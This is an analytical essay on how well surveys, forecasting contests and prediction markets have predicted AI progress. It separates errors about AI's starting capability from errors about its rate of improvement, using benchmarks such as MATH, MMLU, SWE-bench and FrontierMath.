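Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do, and so imagined a harder task. Alexander tested this explanation with the five milestones dated 2022 in the table, which the judges credited to ChatGPT, released by OpenAI three months after the survey closed. No system had publicly met these milestones when respondents answered, so the assumption would have been correct. The median predicted waits were still between four and a half and ten years.

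Respondents forecast such long waits for tasks three months away that, if they were right about the starting level and the finish line, the rate of progress they assumed was 18 to 40 times too slow. An error that large is hard to believe. The tasks were also already feasible in summer 2022 by the surveys' definition, because at least one lab could get AI to do them within a year. Respondents were therefore wrong about the starting level or the finish line, although those outside the labs could not have tried the unreleased model.

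The ChatGPT judgments are easier to dispute than the one about poker. ChatGPT often made up facts, which counts against the claim that it answered factual questions better than an expert. It could also explain a move in a game without giving the real reason for it. Even so, a critic would have to reject all five milestones and the three earlier ones to argue that the 2022 respondents did not misjudge what AI could do.

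The answers also gave little indication of which tasks AI was close to mastering. In 2022, half of the 32 median forecasts were exactly five years away, including the one for poker. The order in which respondents expected AI to master the tasks had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the order in which it did. Moving every date earlier by the same amount would have corrected the average error but not the order.

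The typical date forecast in 2022 was three years later than the one forecast in 2016. The dates would have stayed the same if AI had advanced as the 2016 respondents expected and the 2022 respondents had noticed. If both groups assumed the same rate of progress, a three-year delay over six years means that the 2022 respondents thought AI had made only half the progress the 2016 respondents had expected. Alexander suspects that many people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, regardless of when they are asked.

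### Was the 2016 survey about right?

Alexander judged the 2016 forecasts "just right", with six milestones too early and six too late. The totals do match well. If every 2016 median had been exact, AI would have met 11 of the 32 milestones by the end of 2023, and by his grading it had met 11. (The number falls to nine without the two on which his tables disagree.)

But only five milestones were both due and met. Of the six that AI met ahead of schedule, five involved language or code, such as transcribing speech and writing Python. Of the six that were due but unmet, three involved video games: StarCraft, Angry Birds and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of training. The others were telephone banking, translation and folding laundry. The 2016 respondents were right about the overall pace because the milestones they predicted too late offset those they predicted too early.

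How accurate the forecasts look also depends on which version of the question is scored. Some 2016 respondents were asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images. They said about 2020, which fits Alexander's date of 2021 for that milestone. Others were asked for the probability that AI could do it by 2026. They said 50%, which puts the milestone five years after Alexander's date. Grace and colleagues report that asking for probabilities at fixed dates led to later forecasts in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Forecasts from the half of the 2016 sample who answered that version would therefore have looked slower than those from the other half, whose answers appear to be in the table.

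Events since 2023 make the 2016 forecasts look less accurate, with some too late and others too early. The median date for AI proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066, but AI was solving some of the most famous open problems in mathematics by autumn 2026. The median for folding laundry as well as the best humans was 2021.5, but in November 2026 Ege Erdil still didn't expect robots to do simple physical jobs like this at roughly human speed until 2027 (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

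Late milestones are harder to score than early ones, because a task may be feasible even if no system has done it. Respondents were told to ignore whether any lab would choose to do the work, and a leading lab might have been able to win at Angry Birds for years but never tried. That explanation is less plausible for laundry, because a robot that folded it well would have obvious commercial value.

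### Open problems in mathematics

The largest known forecasting error in these surveys concerns a milestone that was still far away when people answered. In 2023, respondents expected that AI would not solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize problems, until 2050. In the December 2024 survey, the median was about 2054, according to Todd.

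Twenty-one months later, on September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute subject expertise, so there is a strong case that AI solved the problem rather than just helped. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) lists the Riemann hypothesis and two versions of the Navier–Stokes problem among the year's results, so the evidence that AI has reached the milestone no longer depends on a single case.

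The 2024 respondents expected a wait of about 29 years, roughly 17 times too long. Underestimating what AI could already do can't account for most of that error. If they had been right about the rate of progress and how capable AI needed to become, they would have had to overlook past progress that would take 27 years at the pace they assumed.

FrontierMath scores give a rough idea of how much an outdated baseline could have mattered. By September 2026 the record was 94%, according to Todd. Measured in log-odds, o3's jump from 2% to about 24% in December 2024 was about two-fifths of the rise from 2% to 94%, and the other three-fifths came after the survey. Even a respondent who had missed the o3 result would therefore have needed to badly misjudge the rate of progress, the target level or both to forecast 2054.

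Todd's own forecast suggests that he underestimated the rate of progress and overestimated what AI would need to solve an open problem. He had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. Looking back, he says he didn't expect FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He also thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

Another group of experts expected a less demanding milestone to be reached sooner. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports their median probability as 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. It is unclear how much of the difference from the 2054 forecast comes from counting help, because the panel had different members and answered later.

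The surveys' forecasts about mathematics did not steadily improve. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top journal moved from 2066 in the 2016 survey to 2037 in the 2022 survey, a much larger change than for most tasks. But the 2023 respondents put it 22 years away, in 2045. Grace and colleagues combined the answers differently from Alexander's table, which uses medians, so part of the change from 2037 to 2045 may come from the method.

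### Why the date for human-level AI moved 13 years

The surveys also ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The year by which respondents gave this a 50% chance hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, moving from 2061 to 2060. In the 2023 survey, 14 months later, it was 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between those last two surveys.

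Grace and colleagues also widened the sample from two publication venues to six, but this doesn't seem to explain the change, because respondents from the original two venues gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. If respondents had simply discovered that AI was 13 years further along than they had thought, they would have judged every task with a shorter wait than that to be feasible already.

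A faster assumed rate of progress fits better. In 2023 the old date of 2060 was 37 years away and the new one was 24 years away, so covering the same distance would require progress about 1.5 times as fast. The same change in rate would bring the date for a task five years away forward by a little under two years, much closer to the average shift of one year than 13 years would be. Most respondents also said their own area had progressed faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first. Respondents could instead have lowered their view of what human-level AI requires, which would have moved the distant date without changing the nearer ones.

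The small shift in the task dates suggests that many respondents still underrated current AI in 2023. If they had recognized that AI had already met the nine milestones in the table above, and had left their forecasts for the other 23 unchanged, the average date would have moved about 1.2 years earlier, which is more than it actually did. This comparison is rough because the answers were combined in different ways and because half of the respondents could not say that a task was already feasible.

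Unless progress in the year between the surveys was extraordinary, the 13-year shift means that the 2022 respondents, the 2023 respondents, or both were far off. It doesn't show that the 2023 date is accurate.

### All tasks and all occupations

Some respondents in each survey were asked a different question about human-level AI: when would all occupations be fully automatable? An occupation counted as fully automatable when machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people. The answers to the two questions were decades apart, even though respondents to both were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

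| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. If anything, the date for all occupations should be earlier, because some tasks may not belong to any job.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned 1,714 people to answer about tasks and 774 to answer about occupations. Two large random groups from the same population should have about the same average view of how good AI is and how fast it is improving, so neither a level error nor a rate error can explain the gap between their forecasts. The wording must have changed either the endpoint they imagined or how they approached the question.

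Grace and colleagues don't know which, but suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. The most common answers for the last job were in computing and mathematics, the fields where AI has since advanced especially fast. Some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

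The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations looks more regular when measured in waiting times. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 10% chance of being able to do all tasks by 2027 and all occupations by 2037, which are waits of 4 and 14 years. For a 50% chance, the waits were 24 and 93 years. Asking about occupations therefore made the wait 3.5 to 4 times as long at both probabilities. The format of the question about tasks had a smaller effect. Respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

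Wording alone can therefore make a forecast wait two to four times longer, so a miss of that size is weak evidence that forecasters were wrong about the starting level or the rate of progress. The December 2024 mathematics forecast was about 17 times as long as the actual wait, well outside that range. The poker forecast is even further outside it, because it was five years and the actual wait was zero.

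## Did tournaments and prediction markets misjudge the level or the rate?

Level and rate errors are easier to separate in forecasting contests than in surveys of researchers, because contest participants predict a score on a named benchmark and can look up the current record. In the clearest case, a 2021 contest, forecasters mostly misjudged the rate. Several later misses also include a level error, because a better system came out, or already existed in private, while people were still forecasting.

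### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two most notable benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from high school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level.

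When the MATH benchmark came out in January 2021, the best AI system scored about 7%, while computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI progress. The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7%, and they thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual record was 50.3%.

The forecasters expected the odds of success to double, but the odds rose almost fourteenfold. In log-odds, they expected a gain of 0.67 and the actual gain was 2.61, so progress was 3.9 times as fast as they forecast. If they started from the published record of 6.9%, their whole miss was a rate error. Their forecasts for later years (21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025) suggest that they did, because a straight line through all four forecasts on the log-odds scale leads back to about 7% in August 2021.

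Published results may still have understated what the AI of 2021 could do. Researchers had tried only a few systems on MATH, and had not yet had them write out their reasoning or take the most common answer from many attempts. If better elicitation could have raised the score to 16%, half of the miss would have been an error about the starting level. For the level to explain the whole miss, the models of 2021 would have had to be capable of scoring 34%, which seems unlikely from better elicitation alone.

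The measured rate also depends on a single result. Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. If the question had resolved one day earlier, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

The misses on the other three benchmarks were much smaller, and one was in the opposite direction.

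| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +0.44 |
| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 (recognizing images altered to fool AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −0.18 |

For MMLU, the split between level and rate errors depends on which record counts as the baseline. Planned Obsolescence gives 44%, the score of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. From there, progress was 1.8 times as fast as the forecasters expected. But UnifiedQA, another model, had reached 48.9% in October 2020. If the forecasters reasoned from 44%, a little over two-fifths of their miss came from an outdated baseline. The benchmark's leaderboard also lists a version of GPT-3 with extra training at 53.9%. If that score was already public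 in August 2021, the outdated baseline accounts for almost nine-tenths of the miss.

Low effort may not fully explain the forecasters' errors. The prizes did average about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range of outcomes they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, to forecast the MATH record in 2026. The score that AI reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

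### A jump, then a steadier pace

In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt reports that the record on the MATH benchmark was 69.6% in June 2023. The 2021 forecast for that date was 21%, which was too low by 2.15 in log-odds. The gap was already 1.94 in June 2022. On the same scale, the record rose 3.9 times as fast as forecasters had expected in the first year and 1.4 times as fast in the second.

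So the 2021 forecasters missed one large jump but otherwise underestimated the pace only somewhat. The jump counts as a rate error in a forecast from 2021, but by July 2022 anyone could have removed most of the error by looking up the new record, which was 50.3%. Adding the gain that the forecasters had originally expected for the second year gives 65%. Hypermind's forecasters predicted close to that in July 2022, with a median of 64.1% for the following June.

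Steinhardt and the users of Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, also made predictions that July. The Metaculus median was 74%, which was a little too high. Steinhardt calculated that repeating the recent monthly gain in percentage points would give 85%. He also looked at older benchmarks, where progress usually slowed after an early burst, and guessed that MATH would now improve about 60% as fast, which gave 71%. The outcome was at the 41st percentile of his final forecast. Assuming another jump as large as Minerva's in log-odds would have given 93%.

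Hypermind's forecasters did worse on MMLU. The record in July 2022 was 67.5%, the median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 86.4%. Measured from the published record, progress was 4.7 times as fast as the forecasters expected. But Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing models, Minerva and DeepMind's Chinchilla, would already score 74.2%, more than the forecast for a year later. If that combination is the true starting level, the error in the starting level accounts for 37% of the miss.

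The level error may have been even larger. Someone who took part in this contest and a later one commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU questions because they knew GPT-4's result many months before it was public. If OpenAI already had that result when Hypermind's forecasts closed in mid-August 2022, AI had reached the outcome before the forecasting period began, and the whole miss was a level error. Forecasters without inside knowledge couldn't have looked up the true level.

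The same participant suspected that Hypermind's display of current scores led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores, and asked whether some of its 2023 forecasts were left over from 2022. A forecast that nobody has updated is still based on an old starting level, even if the forecaster now knows that level is out of date.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, made individual forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. (*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reverses the numbers of superforecasters and experts.) *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion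 did little to bring the two groups' views together.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the results AI achieved. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for high school students.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
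|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts in this comparison specialized in AI and did better on every row, but Hadshar counts only five to nine of them on the tournament's questions about advanced AI.

Minerva set a new record on MATH while the tournament was under way, so part of the superforecasters' early error was a level error. The typical first-round forecast dates from July 2022, after Minerva's release, but the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the 2024 score was 55%, less than five points above the record. It is hard to believe they saw only about a 5% chance of AI gaining five points in two years. They had probably not heard about the new record and were still reasoning from 7%. The AI experts' first forecasts were higher,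 and Steinhardt suggests that the experts may just have known about Minerva in time.

By the second round, typically in October, the news had spread. In their notes, one participant cited the result of 50.3% against a forecast of 12.7% as a warning not to underestimate future progress. The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was then 80%. Forecasts that were still too low at that stage mostly assumed too slow a rate of progress, at least on MATH. MMLU is harder to judge because GPT-4's result may already have existed.

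Steinhardt compared all of these groups in 2023. He ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and Hypermind. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to judge its forecasts against newer Metaculus forecasts instead of actual scores. The institute's later results confirm that the superforecasters assigned a lower probability to the actual scores than the experts did.

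Both groups also forecast spending on training, which drives progress. They expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million, while Planned Obsolescence predicted that the figure would pass $1 billion by 2025. Expecting so little spending gave both groups a reason to expect slow progress.

Their more distant forecasts cannot yet be scored, and even then a single date would make it hard to separate an error about the level from an error about the rate. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median date for an "advanced AI" system was 2060 and the experts' was 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews and learn a difficult Atari game quickly. On the day the tournament closed, Metaculus forecasts for similar milestones ranged from 2028 to 2040. The wording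 of questions also affected the answers, as it did for the surveyed researchers. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2070, but about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arise within 50 years.

### Why simple rules did as well as people

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Across all 38, individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming no change or a constant trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change assumption, but it didn't beat the constant-trend assumption.

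Few of the questions resembled a fast-moving benchmark, so this is a weaker argument for using simple rules in AI forecasting than it sounds. The questions also covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule scores almost perfectly on questions like these, but it would have done badly on MATH. In October 2022 it would have predicted 50.3% for every later date, and eight months later the record was 69.6%.

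A general bias toward the status quo doesn't explain why the participants' AI forecasts were too low, because they expected far too much change in climate technology. Experts thought that machines would be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and superforecasters thought 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

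Overall accuracy scores also don't show how much the two groups differed on AI. Superforecasters and experts scored nearly the same across the 38 questions, even though the experts had given the four AI outcomes described above an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters.

### What the price of a yes/no question can show

Prediction markets let people trade on whether something will happen. A 45-cent share that pays $1 if AI wins an olympiad gold medal implies a probability of about 45%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, Manifold uses play money, and Metaculus collects probability forecasts without trading.

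A single yes/no price doesn't reveal traders' separate estimates of the starting level and the rate of progress. Ana and Ben disagree about both, but each could pay 50 cents for a share that pays out if the best time horizon reaches 16 hours within a year. The price also depends on the threshold and on how uncertain traders are.

Changes in price give a little more information. If a price jumps on the day of an announcement, traders have learned that AI is better than they thought. They still don't know whether the laboratory made the improvement a week ago or months ago, and they may also raise their estimate of the rate. If prices on many questions rise gradually as ordinary results come in, traders have probably been assuming too slow a rate.

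A market's probability can drift down simply because the deadline is getting closer. Suppose traders believe that a milestone has the same chance of arriving each month and a 50% chance of arriving within a year. After six months without it, they should put the chance for the rest of the year at 29%, even though their view of AI hasn't changed.

The best-documented example is the question of when AI would win gold at the International Math Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described his disagreement on this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. A reader then opened a Manifold market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Jumps of 20 and 30 percentage points appear in its comment log among posts about AI's progress on such problems, including the July 2024 news that a DeepMind system had performed at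 silver-medal level.

The price on Manifold was 82% at one point and 45% at another. Traders argued mostly about the starting level. One pointed out that DeepMind's system couldn't do combinatorics, that it had needed days instead of the 4.5 hours humans get per session, and that OpenAI's o3 was very poor at olympiad problems. Another expected the next model to be good at combinatorics, which is a claim about progress.

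In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's announcement that the result used recently developed techniques and had surprised even many researchers at the company. At least some of the final step was therefore recent progress, rather than an ability that OpenAI had had for months and the doubters had overlooked.

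Minerva's result in 2022 moved Metaculus's median forecast for AI winning olympiad gold from about ten years away to about seven. AI reached a gold-level score in three. If forecasters were only correcting their estimate of the starting level, misjudging the level accounts for 30% of the original error on a ratio scale, and misjudging the rate accounts for the other 70%. The level's share would be smaller if they had also raised their estimate of the rate. Some of the remaining error could also come from misjudging what gold required.

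### Using two markets together

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* covered any AI system at the 2025 contest, including one unseen outside a laboratory, and stood at 52%. Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* counted only models that were public or described in a paper before the contest, and stood at 12%. The second price is almost purely an estimate of the public starting level. If the two prices date from about the same time, traders thought that unseen systems added about 40 percentage points to the chance of a gold medal.

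Traders were right to doubt the public models. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to no, even though OpenAI's private model had succeeded. The comparison is rough, because only nine people had traded in the 12% market and the rules differed in other ways. It also can't separate progress that a laboratory had already made in secret from progress still to come. But a forecasting site could routinely ask such pairs of questions with little effort.

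### When the rules decide the outcome

Some prices moved for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Polymarket also ran a market on olympiad gold in 2025. Struct's record of its trades, *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, lists 929 traders and $1 million in volume. The last buyers of "yes" paid a tenth of a cent, although AI had reached gold-level scores that July. The rules required confirmation from either of two organizations that run their own AI mathematics challenges, and traders evidently didn't expect that confirmation. Scoring AI forecasters by this market would therefore wrongly favor those who doubted AI.

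Kalshi's rules for *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* named similar judges. Polymarket's next question, on gold in 2026, was still trading at 78 cents after AI had performed at that level. Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*, a page that tracks the market, warns that the resolution was ambiguous and that only $2,600 of orders were visible, so a small trade could move the price. Most of the 22-cent gap between the price and $1 probably reflects doubts about the rules.

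### Metaculus's record on AI

Studies of many questions can show whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate progress. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed 111 AI questions it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had resolved clearly by June 2023. It scored the forecasts as they stood when each question closed. For many questions, this favours forecasters who keep up with the news, because little time remains for an error about the rate of progress to grow.

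An earlier analysis, from July 2021, found that forecasters had leaned slightly towards expecting faster progress than occurred, the opposite of the later misses. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes this evidence as weak and inconclusive. It came from 64 questions, all of which had resolved before Minerva, ChatGPT and GPT-4. If the lean was real, forecasters didn't always underestimate the rate, and a correction based on those questions would have made the 2022 forecasts worse.

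Another study, from March 2023, found that Metaculus was less accurate on some AI questions than on its questions overall. In response to a claim that its yes/no forecasts on AI were close to chance, Metaculus analysed all its AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines. Forecasts can be accurate on average and still be far off on the few questions where AI suddenly improves.

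### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), Alpöge obtained it by patiently prompting an unreleased AI model. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier".

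The outcome came only a week after the forecast, so a mistake about the rate could explain the miss by itself only if forecasters had assumed progress was more than 400 times slower than it was. Anthropic's model almost certainly existed a week before the announcement, so the forecasters had either underestimated the best AI at the time or overestimated how capable AI had to be to find a proof.

The forecasters could not have tested a private model, but OpenAI had publicly released 722 manuscripts on October 6 that solved open problems in mathematics, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. A forecaster who knew about those results and still answered 2035 probably misjudged how much further AI had to go.

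## What went wrong in forecasts made a year ahead for 2025 and 2026?

People who forecast AI's benchmark scores a year ahead did fairly well for 2025 and much worse for 2026. Some forecasts for 2025 were too high and others too low. For 2026, AI passed several of the forecast scores within weeks or months, partly because forecasters started from outdated scores and partly because progress sped up.

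### The AI Digest survey on 2025

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest invited the public to make forecasts for 2025. The 421 respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. Epoch AI reports that 73% of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. They also expected faster progress than most people did. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, a milestone that the researchers surveyed in 2023 put in 2047.

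Respondents predicted what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which sharply raised the best scores on two of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score (before / after o3) | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning engineering | 0.60 / 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% / 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
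| Cybench | Contests for security professionals | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2% / 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the AI starts with and 1 matches the level human experts reached. The median respondent expected a gain of 0.49 and the actual gain was 0.52, so both the level and the rate look right. But the outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better, in which case the forecast was too low.

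The other four benchmarks have percentage scores, so the table below gives their errors in log-odds. SWE-bench and FrontierMath each have two rows because a respondent who answered after o3 might have started from either the new record or the old one. A positive error means AI was better, or improved faster, than respondents assumed.

| Benchmark and assumed baseline | Level error | Expected gain | Actual gain | Rate error | Total miss |
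|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 35% | 0 | 1.11 | 2.14 | +1.03 | +1.03 |
| OSWorld, 24.5% | 0 | 1.53 | 2.10 | +0.57 | +0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 71.7% | 0 | 1.06 | 0.51 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 55% (stale) | +0.73 | 1.79 | 0.51 | −1.28 | −0.55 |
| FrontierMath, 24% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.78 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| FrontierMath, 2% (stale) | +2.74 | 3.49 | 0.78 | −2.71 | +0.03 |

The four expected gains, measured from the newest baselines, add up to 4.4 and the actual gains add up to 5.5, so progress was about 1.2 times as fast as the median respondent expected. In the first year of the 2021 contest on MATH, progress was 3.9 times as fast as expected.

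### Cybersecurity and computer use

The largest miss was on Cybench, where respondents expected the odds of success to triple, but they rose more than eightfold. Some of the respondents who explained their answers argued loosely from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating the benchmark's past scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because these would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks and would attract scrutiny. These respondents may have judged AI's abilities correctly but been wrong about what companies would publish.

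Many respondents had allowed for a high score. Some gave a range they were 80% confident would contain the result, and the Cybench result fell inside 70% of those ranges.

The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld may have started from the wrong level, although the published figures suggest that only the rate was wrong. The survey's organizers listed o3 scores for SWE-bench and FrontierMath but not for Cybench or OSWorld. If o3 was as large an advance on Cybench as on SWE-bench, the best AI could already have scored about 53% on Cybench, and the starting level would account for 71% of the miss. An advance of that size would more than explain the miss on OSWorld. This is speculative, because a model that is much better at fixing software isn't necessarily much better at hacking or using a desktop.

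OSWorld's maintainers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so scores from before and after July may not be comparable. The outcome is also uncertain. Epoch AI first used a score of 66.3%, which would make progress 1.2 times as fast as forecast, and later corrected it to 72.6%, which makes progress 1.4 times as fast.

### Overestimating progress in software

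Respondents overestimated the rate of progress on SWE-bench Verified whichever baseline they used. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the 413 people on the 2025 leaderboard answered before OpenAI announced o3, and 275 answered afterwards. When the first group answered, the published record was 55%, so a forecast of 88% implied a gain of 1.79 in log-odds. The actual gain over the whole period, including o3, was 1.24. For people who knew o3's score, the expected gain from that score was about twice the actual one. Anyone who answered after o3 but still used 55% would have expected progress at 3.5 times the actual rate, and the outdated baseline would have hidden more than half of that error.

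Some respondents gave good reasons for high forecasts. Many companies tuned their models for this benchmark, which Anthropic often listed first when announcing a new model, and benchmark scores usually approach their ceiling soon after they start to climb steeply. Epoch AI finds it slightly puzzling that the record didn't get closer to 90%. Flawed problems probably don't explain it, because other analyses estimate that only 5% to 10% of the problems have errors, and models had collectively solved 87% of them. Even if errors had capped scores at 90%, respondents would still have overestimated the rate of progress. On a log-odds scale that ends at 90%, they expected about three times the actual gain.

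Expecting fast progress in general helped forecasters on some benchmarks but not others. Staff of the AI Futures Project did especially well on Cybench compared with other respondents. But Jonas Vollmer, the highest-ranked of the staff the project named, did worst on SWE-bench, and two colleagues did worst on RE-Bench, because they all predicted too much progress.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had also thought a leap in AI software skills was plausible in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing reasonably strong arguments that the 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, about 1.8 doublings short of that. The starting level was publicly known, so the scenario was too optimistic about the rate of progress. Progress still sped up, as Greenblatt estimates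 a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

### Behind the accurate FrontierMath forecast

The median forecast for FrontierMath was within one percentage point of the outcome. It was a sound forecast of the rate of progress for a respondent who started from o3's 24%. A respondent who answered after o3 but started from 2% would have made two very large errors that almost exactly cancelled, underestimating the starting level by 2.74 in log-odds and expecting progress 4.5 times too fast.

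The overall median combined two groups of forecasts that were wrong in opposite directions. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the outcome, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% too high. If those are percentage points, the two medians were roughly 11% and 51%, so the accurate overall median of 40% was not typical of either group.

On that reading, people who answered before o3 expected about half of the gain that followed. The published record was 2% when they answered, so o3's jump counts toward the rate of progress, and o3 passed their year-end forecast within weeks.

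People who answered after o3 overshot, and Epoch AI suggests that they read too much into o3's result. Part of the overshoot may simply come from a starting score that was too high. OpenAI reported 24% for o3, but the model scored 18.7% on Epoch AI's tests, which decided the outcome. Respondents who trusted OpenAI's figure therefore started 0.32 too high in log-odds. If their median forecast was 51%, this accounts for about three-quarters of the overshoot, and their estimate of the rate of progress was nearly right.

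If Epoch AI meant its 30% and 10% as percentages of the outcome, the medians were about 28% and 45%. The group that answered after o3 would then have slightly underestimated the rate of progress, but the inflated baseline would still have made its median too high.

The forecast described above as sound looks less so because of the same difference in test conditions. On Epoch AI's tests alone, the log-odds rose by 1.09 during the year. A respondent who forecast a rise from 24% to 40% expected a gain of only 0.75. The 40% forecast was right because the baseline was too high by almost as much as the expected gain was too small.

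### The LEAP forecast of time horizons

The best-documented forecasts for 2026 come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute, which also organized the 2022 tournament, surveys the panel's more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

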